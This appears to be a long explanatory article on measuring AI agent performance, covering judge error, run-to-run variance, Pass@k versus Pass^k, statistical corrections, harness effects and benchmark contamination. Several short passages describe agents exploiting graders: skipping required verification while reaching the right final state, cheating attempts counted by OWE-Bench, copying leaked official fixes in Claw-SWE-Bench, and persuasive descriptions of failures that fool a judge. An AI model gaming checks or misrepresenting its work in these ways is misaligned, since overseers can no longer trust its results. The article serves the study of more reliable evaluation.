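Agents can also reach the right result while skipping required work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of reported successes had the correct final state but broke the required procedure. For example, an agent might refund $72 without first verifying the customer. The agent may not intend to cheat, but a grader that checks only the final state would give it full marks for work it didn't do.

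To measure cheating in real runs, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent acts on the idea and its commands make the purpose clear. Failed attempts count, but suspicious reasoning alone doesn't, because the amount of reasoning shown varies widely between models. LLMs review every run, and people check each flagged case before it counts. The human check removes false alarms but can't recover attempts the LLMs missed.

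Claw-Eval was not among the ten benchmarks that BenchJack audited. It adds its grading scripts only after the agent stops, which prevents one common flaw. A similar audit of its public code could look for others.

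## How far does a score move by chance, and can judge error be corrected?

An agent that attempts the same benchmark twice will rarely get exactly the same score. A judge's biases tend to repeat from run to run, but part of any score is luck, which can enter in four places:

| Source of variation | In the kettle example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of tasks | The benchmark happens to contain a simple refund policy instead of a complicated one | Recalculate the score on random selections of the tasks |
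| Agent's run | The agent reads the policy in one run and guesses the deduction in another | Repeat the task with identical tool responses |
| Environment | The refund service times out, or the simulated customer words a reply differently | Let the tools and the customer vary, and compare the spread |
| Judge | The judge accepts the email once and rejects it the next time | Grade one saved run many times |

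### The luck of the tasks

If an agent passes a share *p* of *N* unrelated tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 140 (70.4%) of Claw-Eval's 199 general and dialogue tasks in all three runs. The standard error is 3.2 points, so the interval runs from 64% to 77%.

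That interval applies to tasks of this kind in general, so someone who only wants to know how Opus did on these 199 tasks can ignore it. Applying it more broadly also assumes that the test items represent the larger population, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and no agent benchmark is a random sample of office work.

Two agents that attempt the same tasks share much of this luck, because an easy set helps both. It is therefore better to compare them task by task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently passed five fewer tasks than Opus. Even if those five were the only tasks on which the two differed, this would be weak evidence that Opus is more consistent, because five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. If each also consistently passed some tasks that the other did not, the evidence is weaker still.

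Repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. Im's 2,160 customer-service runs cover 90 tasks, with 24 runs each. If the runs were independent, the 56.2% agreement between the judge and state scoring would have a margin of error of about 2 points. Im instead used a bootstrap, resampling whole tasks 10,000 times and recalculating the agreement each time. The interval, 49.6% to 62.7%, is about three times as wide.

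Near-duplicate tasks cause the same problem. *Reward Engine* (2026) uses 104 task versions from Claw-Eval, but they come from 68 scenarios, 36 of which appear in two languages. If an agent always did equally well in both languages, the 104 versions would measure its score only about as precisely as 61 independent tasks.

### The luck of the run

An agent's average score can stay the same while many of its individual results change. Im ran 50 airline tasks in two setups that should have been equivalent, with the same model and random seed. The agent passed 18 tasks (36%) in each setup, but seven tasks passed only in the first and another seven only in the second, so 14 of the 50 results changed. A coded check graded the tasks, so an LLM judge can't have caused these changes.

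On Claw-Eval's general tasks, a typical model's average score had a standard deviation of 1.2 points between runs. Ye and colleagues conclude that this is much smaller than the gaps between models. It is much smaller than the full range of scores, from 41.7% to 81.3%, but six of the 13 gaps between models ranked next to each other are under 1.2 points. Averaging three runs reduces this standard deviation to about 0.7 points, which is also Sonnet's lead over Opus on these tasks.

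Some results were less stable. The standard deviation was 5.0 points for Qwen 3.5 on the multimodal tasks and 4.7 points for MiMo V2 Omni on the dialogues. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so a very small value may be due to chance.

### Pass@k and Pass^k

Two measures separate what an agent can do from what it does reliably. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent passes in at least one of *k* runs. Pass^k is the share that it passes in all *k*. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of passing, a task's expected contributions are:

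```
Pass@k:  1 − (1 − p)^k
Pass^k:  p^k
```

Three agents with the same average pass rate of 90% can look very different on these measures:

| Chance of passing each task | Average pass rate | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% |
| 100% on 80% of tasks, 50% on the rest | 90% | 97.5% | 82.5% |
| 100% on 90% of tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first agent can do every task but might fail any of them on a given attempt. The third always passes nine-tenths of the tasks and always fails the rest, so a company could safely give it the ones it passes.

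The difference between the share of tasks a model passes at least once and the share it passes every time is the share with mixed results. On Claw-Eval, Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro each passed 165 of the 199 tasks at least once. Sonnet passed 135 every time and Gemini passed 115, so Sonnet had mixed results on 30 tasks and Gemini on 50.

Pass^k is the more relevant measure for an agent that issues refunds unsupervised, because each failure costs someone money. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test three drafts and keep the one that works. Both depend on *k*, so figures with different values of *k* aren't comparable. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each task has a Pass^3 of 73% but a Pass^10 of 35%.

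The runs must also be independent attempts. *Reward Engine* gives its agent three rounds on each task, and later rounds build on earlier ones. The paper notes that success over these rounds is a different measure from success over the three independent trials behind Claw-Eval's leaderboard.

False passes by the judge raise Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs passes, while false fails lower Pass^k, the chance that all k runs pass. Suppose the judge's errors are independent from run to run. If it wrongly passes 10% of failed runs, an agent that never completes a certain task still has a 27% chance of at least one pass in three runs. If it wrongly fails 5% of good runs, an agent that always succeeds has only an 86% chance of three passes.

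### Different measures, different leaders

In Claw-Eval's April 2026 results, Sonnet had the highest average score on the 199 tasks, 81.4% against 80.4% for Opus, but Opus led on Pass^3, 70.4% to 67.8%. On the multimodal tasks, Opus had the highest average score and GPT-5.4 led on Pass^3 by one task. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores are now mainly useful as evidence about the measures.

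Later benchmarks show the same pattern. In *ClawTrack*, from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led on Pass@3 (76.4%) and average task score, but Claude Opus 4.8 had the higher Pass^3, 51.1% against 46.7%. Across the 67 sets of results summarized in *ClawProBench*, agents passed an average of 56.2% of scenarios at least once in three runs but met the benchmark's strict three-run standard on only 35.3%.

Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in consistency. On a separate set of *ClawProBench* tasks, Doubao Seed 2.0 Code scored 73.2% and GPT-5.3 Codex 71.6%, but their strict pass rates were 52.9% and 38.2%.

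### When tools fail at random

Ye and colleagues studied one kind of environmental variation by making tools fail on purpose. They ran three models on the 161 general tasks, with each call to a mock service having a 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% chance of an injected fault. 30% of the faults only delay the call, so at the highest setting 42% of calls return an error. Even then, an agent that keeps retrying will usually get through, because four errors in a row happen only about 3% of the time.

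Pass@3 barely fell, while Pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Opus was the most resilient of the three models, but its Pass^3 still dropped from 70.8% to 56.5% at the highest setting, and its Pass@3 from about 81% to 77%.

Ye and colleagues conclude that faults damage consistency far more than peak capability. Their results fit this, but some of the contrast follows from how the two metrics are defined. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass^3 is the chance that all three do. Suppose faults lower an agent's chance of passing a task from 95% to 85%. Pass@3 falls from 99.99% to 99.7%, while Pass^3 falls from 86% to 61%. On a task the agent rarely passes, the contrast is reversed. If its chance falls from 15% to 5%, Pass@3 drops from 39% to 14%, while Pass^3 stays close to zero. Strong agents usually pass most tasks, so almost any new difficulty will lower their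 Pass^3 more than their Pass@3.

### Twenty-three reruns of one benchmark

Vaghasiya and colleagues measured the combined effect of all the sources of variation except the choice of tasks. They ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same setup and the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 passes) to 76.8% (73 passes), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The standard deviation is a better guide than the 18.9-point range to how far a single score can be trusted, because a range grows with the number of runs. For 23 runs, the range is typically almost four standard deviations, which here would be about 21 points. If two equally good agents each have one run, and both vary this much, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so a 10-point lead would not be unusual. Averaging five runs per agent reduces that standard deviation to 3.4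 points.

If the results of different tasks vary independently, the standard deviation of the score on 95 tasks is largest when every task has the same chance of passing. With a mean of 69.4%, that maximum is √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or about 4.7 points. The observed standard deviation of 5.4 points is slightly higher, but it comes from only 23 runs. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 4.2 to 7.6 points.

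The limit is also higher than is realistic, because some tasks are much easier than others. Suppose the agent always passes 45 tasks, always fails 9, and has an even chance of passing each of the other 41. The mean is still about 69%, but the standard deviation is only 3.4 points. The reruns varied more than that, which suggests that something sometimes shifted the results of many tasks in the same direction. An outage at a popular tool server or an update to one of the models could do this, but the published figures don't show whether either happened.

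The reruns can't isolate the judge, because everything else changed with it. In each one, the agent took new routes through live tools, and the default scorer wrote new criteria and then gave a new verdict. Vaghasiya and colleagues describe the experiment that would isolate it, which is to save one set of trajectories and grade them repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new ones. Adding two further stages would separate the remaining sources:

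| Stage | Kept fixed | Repeated | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trajectories and criteria | Verdicts | Randomness in the judge's verdicts |
| 2 | Trajectories | Criteria and verdicts | The same, plus changes in the criteria |
| 3 | Tool responses and criteria | Agent's runs and verdicts | Randomness in the agent and the verdicts |
| 4 | Criteria | Agent's runs, live tools and verdicts | The same as stage 3, plus changes in the environment |

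Stage 3 is the hardest, since an agent may make a call for which no recorded response exists. Mock services would avoid that problem.

The judge's effect on the variation in scores might be modest. Im's judge changed its verdict on only 1.8% of runs when it graded them twice. That rate alone would give scores on a 95-task benchmark a standard deviation of about 1 point. LiveMCPBench's scorer is probably noisier because its criteria change. But the variances of independent sources add, so even if the judge alone produced a standard deviation of 3 points, removing its noise would reduce the total only from 5.4 to 4.5 points.

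### Correcting for known error rates

Repetition averages out luck, but it doesn't remove an error that the judge makes every time. If the judge's error rates are known, a formula can correct the score for them. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also produce false positives and false negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

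Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of failed runs that it fails. The judge's passes consist of the successes it recognizes and the failures it wrongly accepts:

**observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)**

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

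Suppose a good judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The divisor is then 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85. If the judge passes 40% of an agent's runs, the estimated true rate is (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 35.3%. This estimate is fairly stable, since it would be 33.7% if the specificity were really 0.88 and 36.8% if it were 0.92.

Without the correction, this judge would make agents look more alike than they are. Agents that truly succeed 30% and 80% of the time would score 35.5% and 78%, which shrinks a 50-point gap to 42.5 points. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge generally overrates weak agents and underrates strong ones. This judge overrates agents with a true success rate below about 67% and underrates those above it.

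Im's main judge on tau2-bench is a much harder case. According to the human labels, agents truly succeeded in an estimated 56.8% of all runs. The judge's false passes made up 39.9% of all runs and its false fails 1.8%:

```
observed rate = 56.8% − 1.8% + 39.9%       = 94.9%
sensitivity   = (56.8 − 1.8) / 56.8        = 0.9683
specificity   = (43.2 − 39.9) / 43.2       = 0.0764
divisor       = 0.9683 + 0.0764 − 1        = 0.0447
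true rate     = (0.949 + 0.0764 − 1) / 0.0447 = 56.8%
```

The answer is right only because the error rates and the observed rate come from the same labelled runs. In practice, someone would estimate the error rates from the labelled runs and apply them to the rest. Across all 2,160 runs, the judge passed 95.6%, just 0.7 points more than the labelled sample implied. Putting 95.6% into the formula gives an estimated true rate of 72.5%, which is almost 16 points too high.

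The small divisor causes the trouble. This judge would pass 92.4% of the runs of an agent that never succeeded and 96.8% of the runs of one that always did. The formula divides by the difference, which is only 4.4 points, so it magnifies any error. The estimate would be 22% if the specificity were two points lower and 70% if it were two points higher.

The human labels are too few to estimate the specificity that precisely, because only 52 of the 120 labelled runs were failures. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a standard error of about 46 percentage points for the corrected rate, even before allowing for correlation between runs of the same task. The interval for the corrected rate therefore runs from 0% to 100%.

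### Combining a few human labels with many judge verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is simpler. People grade a random sample of the runs, and the judge grades all of them. The method then subtracts the judge's average error on the sample from its pass rate on the rest. On the tau2-bench sample, the judge's pass rate was 94.9%, 38.1 points above the correct rate of 56.8%. Subtracting 38.1 points from the judge's 95.6% pass rate on the remaining runs gives 57.5%. This correction doesn't involve dividing by a small number, which would magnify the error.

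A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

**estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on the sample)**

When λ is 1, this is the simple subtraction. When λ is 0, it ignores the judge and uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses the value that should give the smallest variance, so a poor judge has little influence. For the tau2-bench judge, λ would be at most about 0.23:

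| Method | Estimated true success rate |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 95.6% |
| Correction with the judge's error rates | 72.5% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 57.5% |
| PPI++ | 57.0% |
| Human labels alone | 56.8% |

The last three agree because they all rely heavily on the same 120 human labels. The judge is so poor that none of them can get much new information from it.

A good judge does add information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the variance of each method. Suppose that the good judge from the earlier example grades an agent's runs on unrelated tasks, and that people also grade a random 200 of them. The formulas give these 95% margins around the estimate of 35.3%:

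| Method | 300 more runs graded only by the judge | Unlimited runs graded only by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.6 points | ±6.6 points |
| Correction with the judge's error rates | ±7.9 | ±4.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.8 | ±3.9 |
| PPI++ | ±5.1 | ±3.7 |

With 300 more runs, two of the three methods are less precise than ignoring the judge. This matters for agent benchmarks, which typically have only a few hundred tasks. Running the same tasks again would help less than adding new ones, because related runs provide less information.

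The error-rate correction also needs an accurate judge. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be more precise than the human labels alone, even with unlimited judged runs. At 90%, the correction is more precise only when the agent's true success rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on chatbot answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

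The correction still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. In 100 random splits of the data, its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model being graded. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

### Can one set of labels serve several agents?

Human labels are expensive, which is a reason to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every agent. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction partly because it allows this. Suppose people label runs of an older agent that succeeds half the time, and the good judge passes 52.5% of them. A new agent succeeds 80% of the time, and the judge passes 78% of its runs. Subtracting the 2.5-point error measured on the older agent gives 75.5%, which is 4.5 points too low. The error-rate correction gives (0.78 + 0.90 −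 1) / 0.85 = 0.80, which matches the new agent's true success rate.

This correction works only if the judge is equally accurate for every agent. Suppose agents A and B both succeed 60% of the time, but B describes its failures so persuasively that the judge's specificity drops from 0.90 to 0.80. The judge passes 61% of A's runs and 65% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 60% and 64.7%, which widens B's false lead from 4 points to 4.7. With a smaller divisor, the lead would grow much more.

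Fiedler found a severe example on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right from wrong answers when it graded Gemma, with a divisor of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
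| Error-rate correction, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error-rate correction, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction reversed the ranking with apparently great confidence. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's divisor for each model and how much it differs between models, and making weaker claims when the divisor is small or the difference is large. These results come from exam answers, but a judge's accuracy can also vary between agents. The *ClawBench* judge passed most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's successful runs but none of GPT-5.4's.

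Separate random samples for each agent are therefore safer, because a benchmark designer can ensure that a sample is random but not that a judge is equally accurate for every agent. Labelling 100 runs for each of 14 agents would take about 250 hours at the 10.8 minutes per task that Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed. The subtraction method also works with partial credit, so it would suit Claw-Eval's scores. Ye and colleagues have already had people score 300 rubric items, but a correction would require the judge's average error for each agent, not just the share of exact matches.

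All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If the annotators believe an email about a refund that the agent never issued, the correction will move the judge's score towards their mistake, and the confidence interval won't reveal it.

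## What happens to a score when a benchmark is reused?

Once a benchmark is public, others can reuse it in ways its designers never tested. They can run it in a different harness, copy its tasks into a new benchmark, quote its scores when they release a model, or train models on similar tasks. Any of these can change what a score means, even though the benchmark's name stays the same.

### The same tasks in a different harness

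Besides its tasks and rules for success, a benchmark usually includes a system prompt, a format for tool calls, rules for retrying after an error, and a limit on the number of steps. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tasks and success rules but replaces the rest. It reduces each benchmark to its instructions, tools and environment, then runs them all in one shared harness that calls the model, carries out its tool calls and handles errors the same way for every benchmark. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the environment, and the benchmark's own criteria determine whether the agent succeeded. For the kettle task, UniACE would keep the customer's message, the refund tool, the shop's data and the $72 target, but drop the original system prompt and step limit.

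Zhu and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into this harness and compared the results with published scores from the original software. Scores moved in both directions, as these examples show:

| Tasks | Model | Original harness | UniACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, databases | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| | Llama 2 70B | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
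| tau2-bench, telecom | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 85.1% |
| | GPT-4.1 mini | 48.9% | 69.3% |

On the database tasks, AgentBench's own harness required the model to write its actions as text and often couldn't parse them. The shared harness uses structured tool calls, which probably explains most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain.

The τ-bench result is stranger because GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook the much stronger GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's longer replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. If so, the score mostly reflects how well the model fits the shared harness, which doesn't suit every model equally well. Gemini 3 Flash, a far newer model, scored only 24.4% on the same tasks in the same harness, which is also hard to attribute to lack of ability.

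An LLM classifier attributed 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures to output that the harness couldn't parse and another 24.5% to running out of steps. A different format or a larger step limit might have turned some of these failures into successes.

The original scores in this comparison come from earlier publications. Some models may have changed since then while keeping the same name, so the harness may not account for every difference in scores.

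A change of harness can affect safety scores too. On Agent-SafetyBench, Llama 3.1 70B behaved safely in 31.2% of cases in the original harness and 21.0% in the shared one. Zhu and colleagues think the shared harness carried out more of the model's actions. An agent can't do harm with a tool if it fails to format the call correctly, so a harness that makes tool calls hard to format can make a model look safer than it is.

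*WildClawBench* offers a cleaner comparison, because the same team ran four models on the same 60 tasks in four harnesses:

| Model | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.3% | 48.4% | 56.8% | 50.7% |
| GLM 5 | 42.6% | 31.0% | 38.9% | 46.4% |
| MiMo V2 Pro | 40.2% | 29.9% | 35.3% | 48.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.8% | 32.0% | 35.8% | 37.1% |

GPT-5.4 came first in every harness, but its lead over the next model ranged from 2.6 points in Hermes Agent to 17.9 in Codex CLI, which OpenAI makes. MiMo came last in two harnesses and second in another. With 60 tasks, differences of a few points could be chance, but MiMo's 18-point range across harnesses is harder to explain that way. The main leaderboard ranks models only by how well they work in OpenClaw.

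### How a minimal adapter hid a model's ability

Some of the clearest evidence of a harness effect comes from programming tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose harnesses on 350 real software problems from GitHub, a code-sharing site. The agent has to produce a patch, a file that lists changes to the code in a strict format, and the project's own tests check whether the patch solves the problem.

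GLM 5.1 ran in OpenClaw with two different adapters, the software that connects the harness to the benchmark. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write the patch itself, while with the full one it edited the files and the software generated the patch from the changes. Averaged over three runs, the model solved 19.3% of the problems with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one.

Most of that gap came from formatting errors. With the minimal adapter, 69.1% of the patches couldn't be applied, often because of a wrong line number or a missing line break. Among the patches that could be applied, about 62% solved the problem, compared with about 72% for the full adapter. Someone who saw only the 19.3% score might have concluded that GLM 5.1 was bad at programming.

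Even with full adapters, scores depended on the harness. Zheng and colleagues tested seven harnesses with three models. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash and about 10 points for both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Hermes Agent scored highest with all three models but was not always the cheapest. With DeepSeek, it solved 81.7% of the problems for $36, while GenericAgent solved 71.5% for $12.

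### Live websites and saved copies

Tasks that use the live web have a further problem, because the websites change between runs. UniACE can replace live access with saved pages. To build these collections, Zhu and colleagues downloaded the reference sources supplied with the tasks and checked the copies by hand. They then compared three setups:

| Tasks | Model | Original harness | UniACE, live web | UniACE, saved pages |
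|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, web search | Qwen3 30B | 22.5% | 24.5% | 59.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench, research | Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 84.1% | 30.6% | 68.3% |

Every model did better with saved pages. On the live web, some reference pages had disappeared, some sites blocked the agent, and others returned enough advertisements and menus to use up the space available for text. An agent that fails for these reasons may look incompetent when the information wasn't available.

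But saved pages also make the tasks easier. The collection starts from pages that contain the answers, so the agent has much less to search through. Qwen3 read an average of 126,900 tokens (pieces of text) per task on the live web and 16,900 with saved pages. Zhu and colleagues warn against attributing the whole difference to changes in websites.

The saved pages also narrowed the gap between Qwen3 and Gemini from 46.5 points to 19.5. Part of Gemini's advantage on the live web may have come from handling bad search results better, which a user would value. Saved pages are therefore better for comparing models tested months apart, while testing on live pages is a better way to see how an agent copes with the real web.

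### Fifty borrowed tasks

Fifty of Claw-Eval's 300 tasks come from six older benchmarks: 14 from PinchBench, 12 from FinanceQA, 10 from OfficeQA, 5 each from OneMillion-Bench and Video-MME, and 4 from LongVideoBench. Ye and colleagues kept the original prompts and scoring criteria but rebuilt the environment for all 50. They say this allows direct comparison between benchmarks on the shared tasks.

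That claim needs evidence, because the harness results show that identical tasks can produce very different scores. The tools may also matter. An agent in Claw-Eval chooses which parts of a video to inspect, so a video question also tests how well the agent searches. The same question would not have tested this if the original benchmark gave the model a fixed set of frames.

The scoring formula can also change an agent's score. Suppose an agent answers 60% of the borrowed questions correctly, and each question earns either full credit or none. With Claw-Eval's automatic 0.2 points for safe runs, the agent's average score would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Its pass rate would still be 60%, which makes it the better figure to compare with the original benchmark.

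A direct test would be to run the same models on the same 50 tasks in both the original software and Claw-Eval. Ye and colleagues don't report such a test. Each model would need several runs in each setup because results also change by chance. When Im ran 50 airline tasks in two equivalent setups, 14 results changed. At that rate, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. Averaging three runs in each setup reduces it to about 4.3 points, so the test could detect a shift of roughly 9 points or more.

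If the score shifted, the researchers could regrade each setup's saved answers with the other setup's grader. A change in the grades would suggest that the grading contributed to the shift. Otherwise, the cause would be the tools or the harness. The test could support a conclusion about the 50 tasks together but not about each source. For example, only five tasks come from Video-MME, so each one is worth 20 percentage points of that source's score.

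A benchmark that borrows tasks can also inherit their faults. Of the 350 problems in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, 300 come from SWE-bench-Multilingual. Zheng and colleagues found that the environments for these problems still contained the projects' later history, including the official fixes. An agent could take a reference number from the task description, find the matching fix and copy it.

Eight models were retested after the later history was deleted, and none scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Each model had only one run before the change and one after, so the smaller drops could be due to chance, but an 8-point drop is 24 problems. The leak evidently helped some models more than others, so it could have distorted the ranking as well as the scores.

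### Turning coded checks into a judge's checklist

Researchers can also reuse a benchmark's tasks but replace its grader. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the success conditions of two benchmarks as short statements, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, reads the agent's trajectory and decides whether each statement is true. It judges each statement several times, and the majority verdict counts.

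Because the judge needs no access to the environment, a company could use the same method for a booking agent and a messaging agent without writing new code to inspect each database. The agent also gets credit for partial progress, and the researchers can measure how quickly it progresses.

However, the conversion can lose part of the original test. ToolSandbox, one of the two benchmarks, defines both events that must happen and events that must not, but Chong and colleagues converted only the required events. For the kettle task, such a checklist might require the agent to refund $72 and explain the deduction. An agent that did both and also refunded another customer's order would get full marks. The database comparison in tau2-bench, the other benchmark, would detect the extra refund, but a checklist would do so only if it prohibited that refund and the judge noticed it in the transcript.

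Some rankings changed after the conversion. Under the original method, GPT-4o mini passed 100% of the easier airline tasks at least once in 20 attempts, and Mistral Nemo passed 80%. With the checklist and a simulated expert user, GPT-4o mini passed 80% and Mistral Nemo passed 100%. With a non-expert user, GPT-4o mini was ahead again, by 80% to 60%. On ToolSandbox, the two models kept their original order with the expert user and switched places with the non-expert user.

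Chong and colleagues take this as evidence that the user's expertise matters. It may, but they changed the simulated user and the grader together, and the task sets are small (21 airline tasks, 25 retail tasks and 37 ToolSandbox scenarios). The results therefore can't show the checklist's effect, which could be measured by grading the same saved conversations with both the checklist and the original checks.

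### Scores in model releases

Developers often quote benchmark scores when they release a model. According to *WildClawBench*, Tencent did so for Hunyuan3 Preview in May 2026, ByteDance for Seed2.1 in June and Meta for Muse Glimmer in August. To compare such a score with the public leaderboard, a reader needs to know which harness, judge and numbered version of the software the developer used. Changing only the harness moved GPT-5.4's score between 48.4% and 56.8%. The judge is GPT-5.4 by default, but anyone who runs the benchmark can change it with one setting.

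A release can give some of these details in a sentence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compares how often models from different companies cause harm while operating a computer. It states that all of them ran in a generic harness, without the extra protections that OpenAI's customers normally get. This setup makes the comparison fairer, and disclosing it lets readers know that the figures don't describe the finished product.

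Naming the benchmark isn't enough if the benchmark has changed. In April 2026, Scale AI upgraded the judge for MCP-Atlas, made the software retry after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. It then rescored every model on the leaderboard. Its page now supports three different scores for Claude Opus 4.5:

| Score | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 62.3% | An older passage that names Opus 4.5 as the top performer |
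| 69.8% | All 1,000 tasks, with the new method |
| 73.4% | The 500 public tasks, with the new method |

All three are genuine MCP-Atlas scores, and the highest is 11 points above the lowest. Scale AI changed several things at once, so the published figures don't show how much of the 7.5-point rise from the first score to the second came from the judge upgrade. The page lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge but doesn't make clear whether that is the model from before or after the upgrade. Scale AI was right to rescore every model because this keeps the leaderboard consistent, but rescoring can't update old scores already copied into papers and announcements.

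Claw-Eval's growth creates a similar problem. Other groups built on an early version with 104 tasks, while the current one has 300. Even within the current version, "the Claw-Eval score" could mean several things. Ye and colleagues report the 101 multimodal tasks separately because only nine of their 14 models can process images. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, with the last row calculated from the others:

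| Tasks | Average score | Passed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| General (161) | 80.6% | 70.8% |
| General and dialogue (199) | 80.4% | 70.4% |
| Multimodal (101) | 54.7% | 24.8% |
| All 300 | About 72% | 55.0% |

A developer could truthfully report scores from 25% to 81% for this model. A release should therefore name the version, task set, measure, harness and judge. For example, a reader can check a score reported as "70.4% on Claw-Eval's 199 general and dialogue tasks, passed in all three runs, in the benchmark's own harness".

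### Training on similar tasks

Developers can inflate a score by training on a benchmark's own tasks, but they can also train on new tasks that resemble them. Li and colleagues generate tasks in Claw-Eval's style, and other projects make such tasks mainly for training. *ClawGym* (2026) provides 13,500, built by combining the goals of invented users with operations that an OpenClaw agent can perform. *ClawLoop* (2026) trains a model in three rounds and generates 1,024 new tasks for each. The model attempts every task eight times, and the system drops those that are too easy or too hard.

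*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that such tasks cost $0.86 each for imitation learning, in which the model learns by copying successful runs and a judge has to grade each run only once. For reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the grades steer what it learns, they cost $4.36 each and take about 16 minutes to make. A grader that wrongly passes bad work would teach the model to produce more of it, so the designers test and repair each reinforcement learning grader through repeated trial runs. A thousand of these tasks cost less than $4,500, so any serious developer could afford training tasks in the style of a popular benchmark.

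Training on similar tasks can raise a score whether or not what the model learns is useful outside the benchmark. A model trained on thousands of refunds in simulated shops may learn to read a policy carefully before it acts, which would help in any shop. It may also learn that the policy is always in the same folder and that a failed tool always works on the second try, which helps only in the benchmark.

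Keeping the test tasks out of the training set doesn't separate these effects if both sets come from the same source. *ClawGym* draws its test tasks from the same pool as its training data, although no task appears in both. A good score on that test shows that a model hasn't merely memorized the answers, but the model may still have learned habits that work only on tasks from that pool.

Testing a model on several benchmarks, some less like its training tasks than others, gives better evidence of whether it has learned a general skill. *ClawLoop* uses three benchmarks made by other groups: *ClawGym*'s test, *Claw-Eval-Live*, and SkillsBench, which isn't tied to OpenClaw. If training raised a model's score by 20 points on the most similar benchmark and by 3 on the least similar, most of the improvement would be specific to the format. Similar gains on all three would suggest a more general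 skill.

*WildClawBench* creates a more direct risk. Since August 2026, its designers have published complete records of leading models attempting all 60 of its tasks, and they invite people to "mine real long-horizon traces for analysis and training". Outsiders can use the records to check the scores, but a model trained on them has been trained on attempts, many of them successful, at the exact tasks in the test. Developers who report a *WildClawBench* score should say whether they excluded these records from training.

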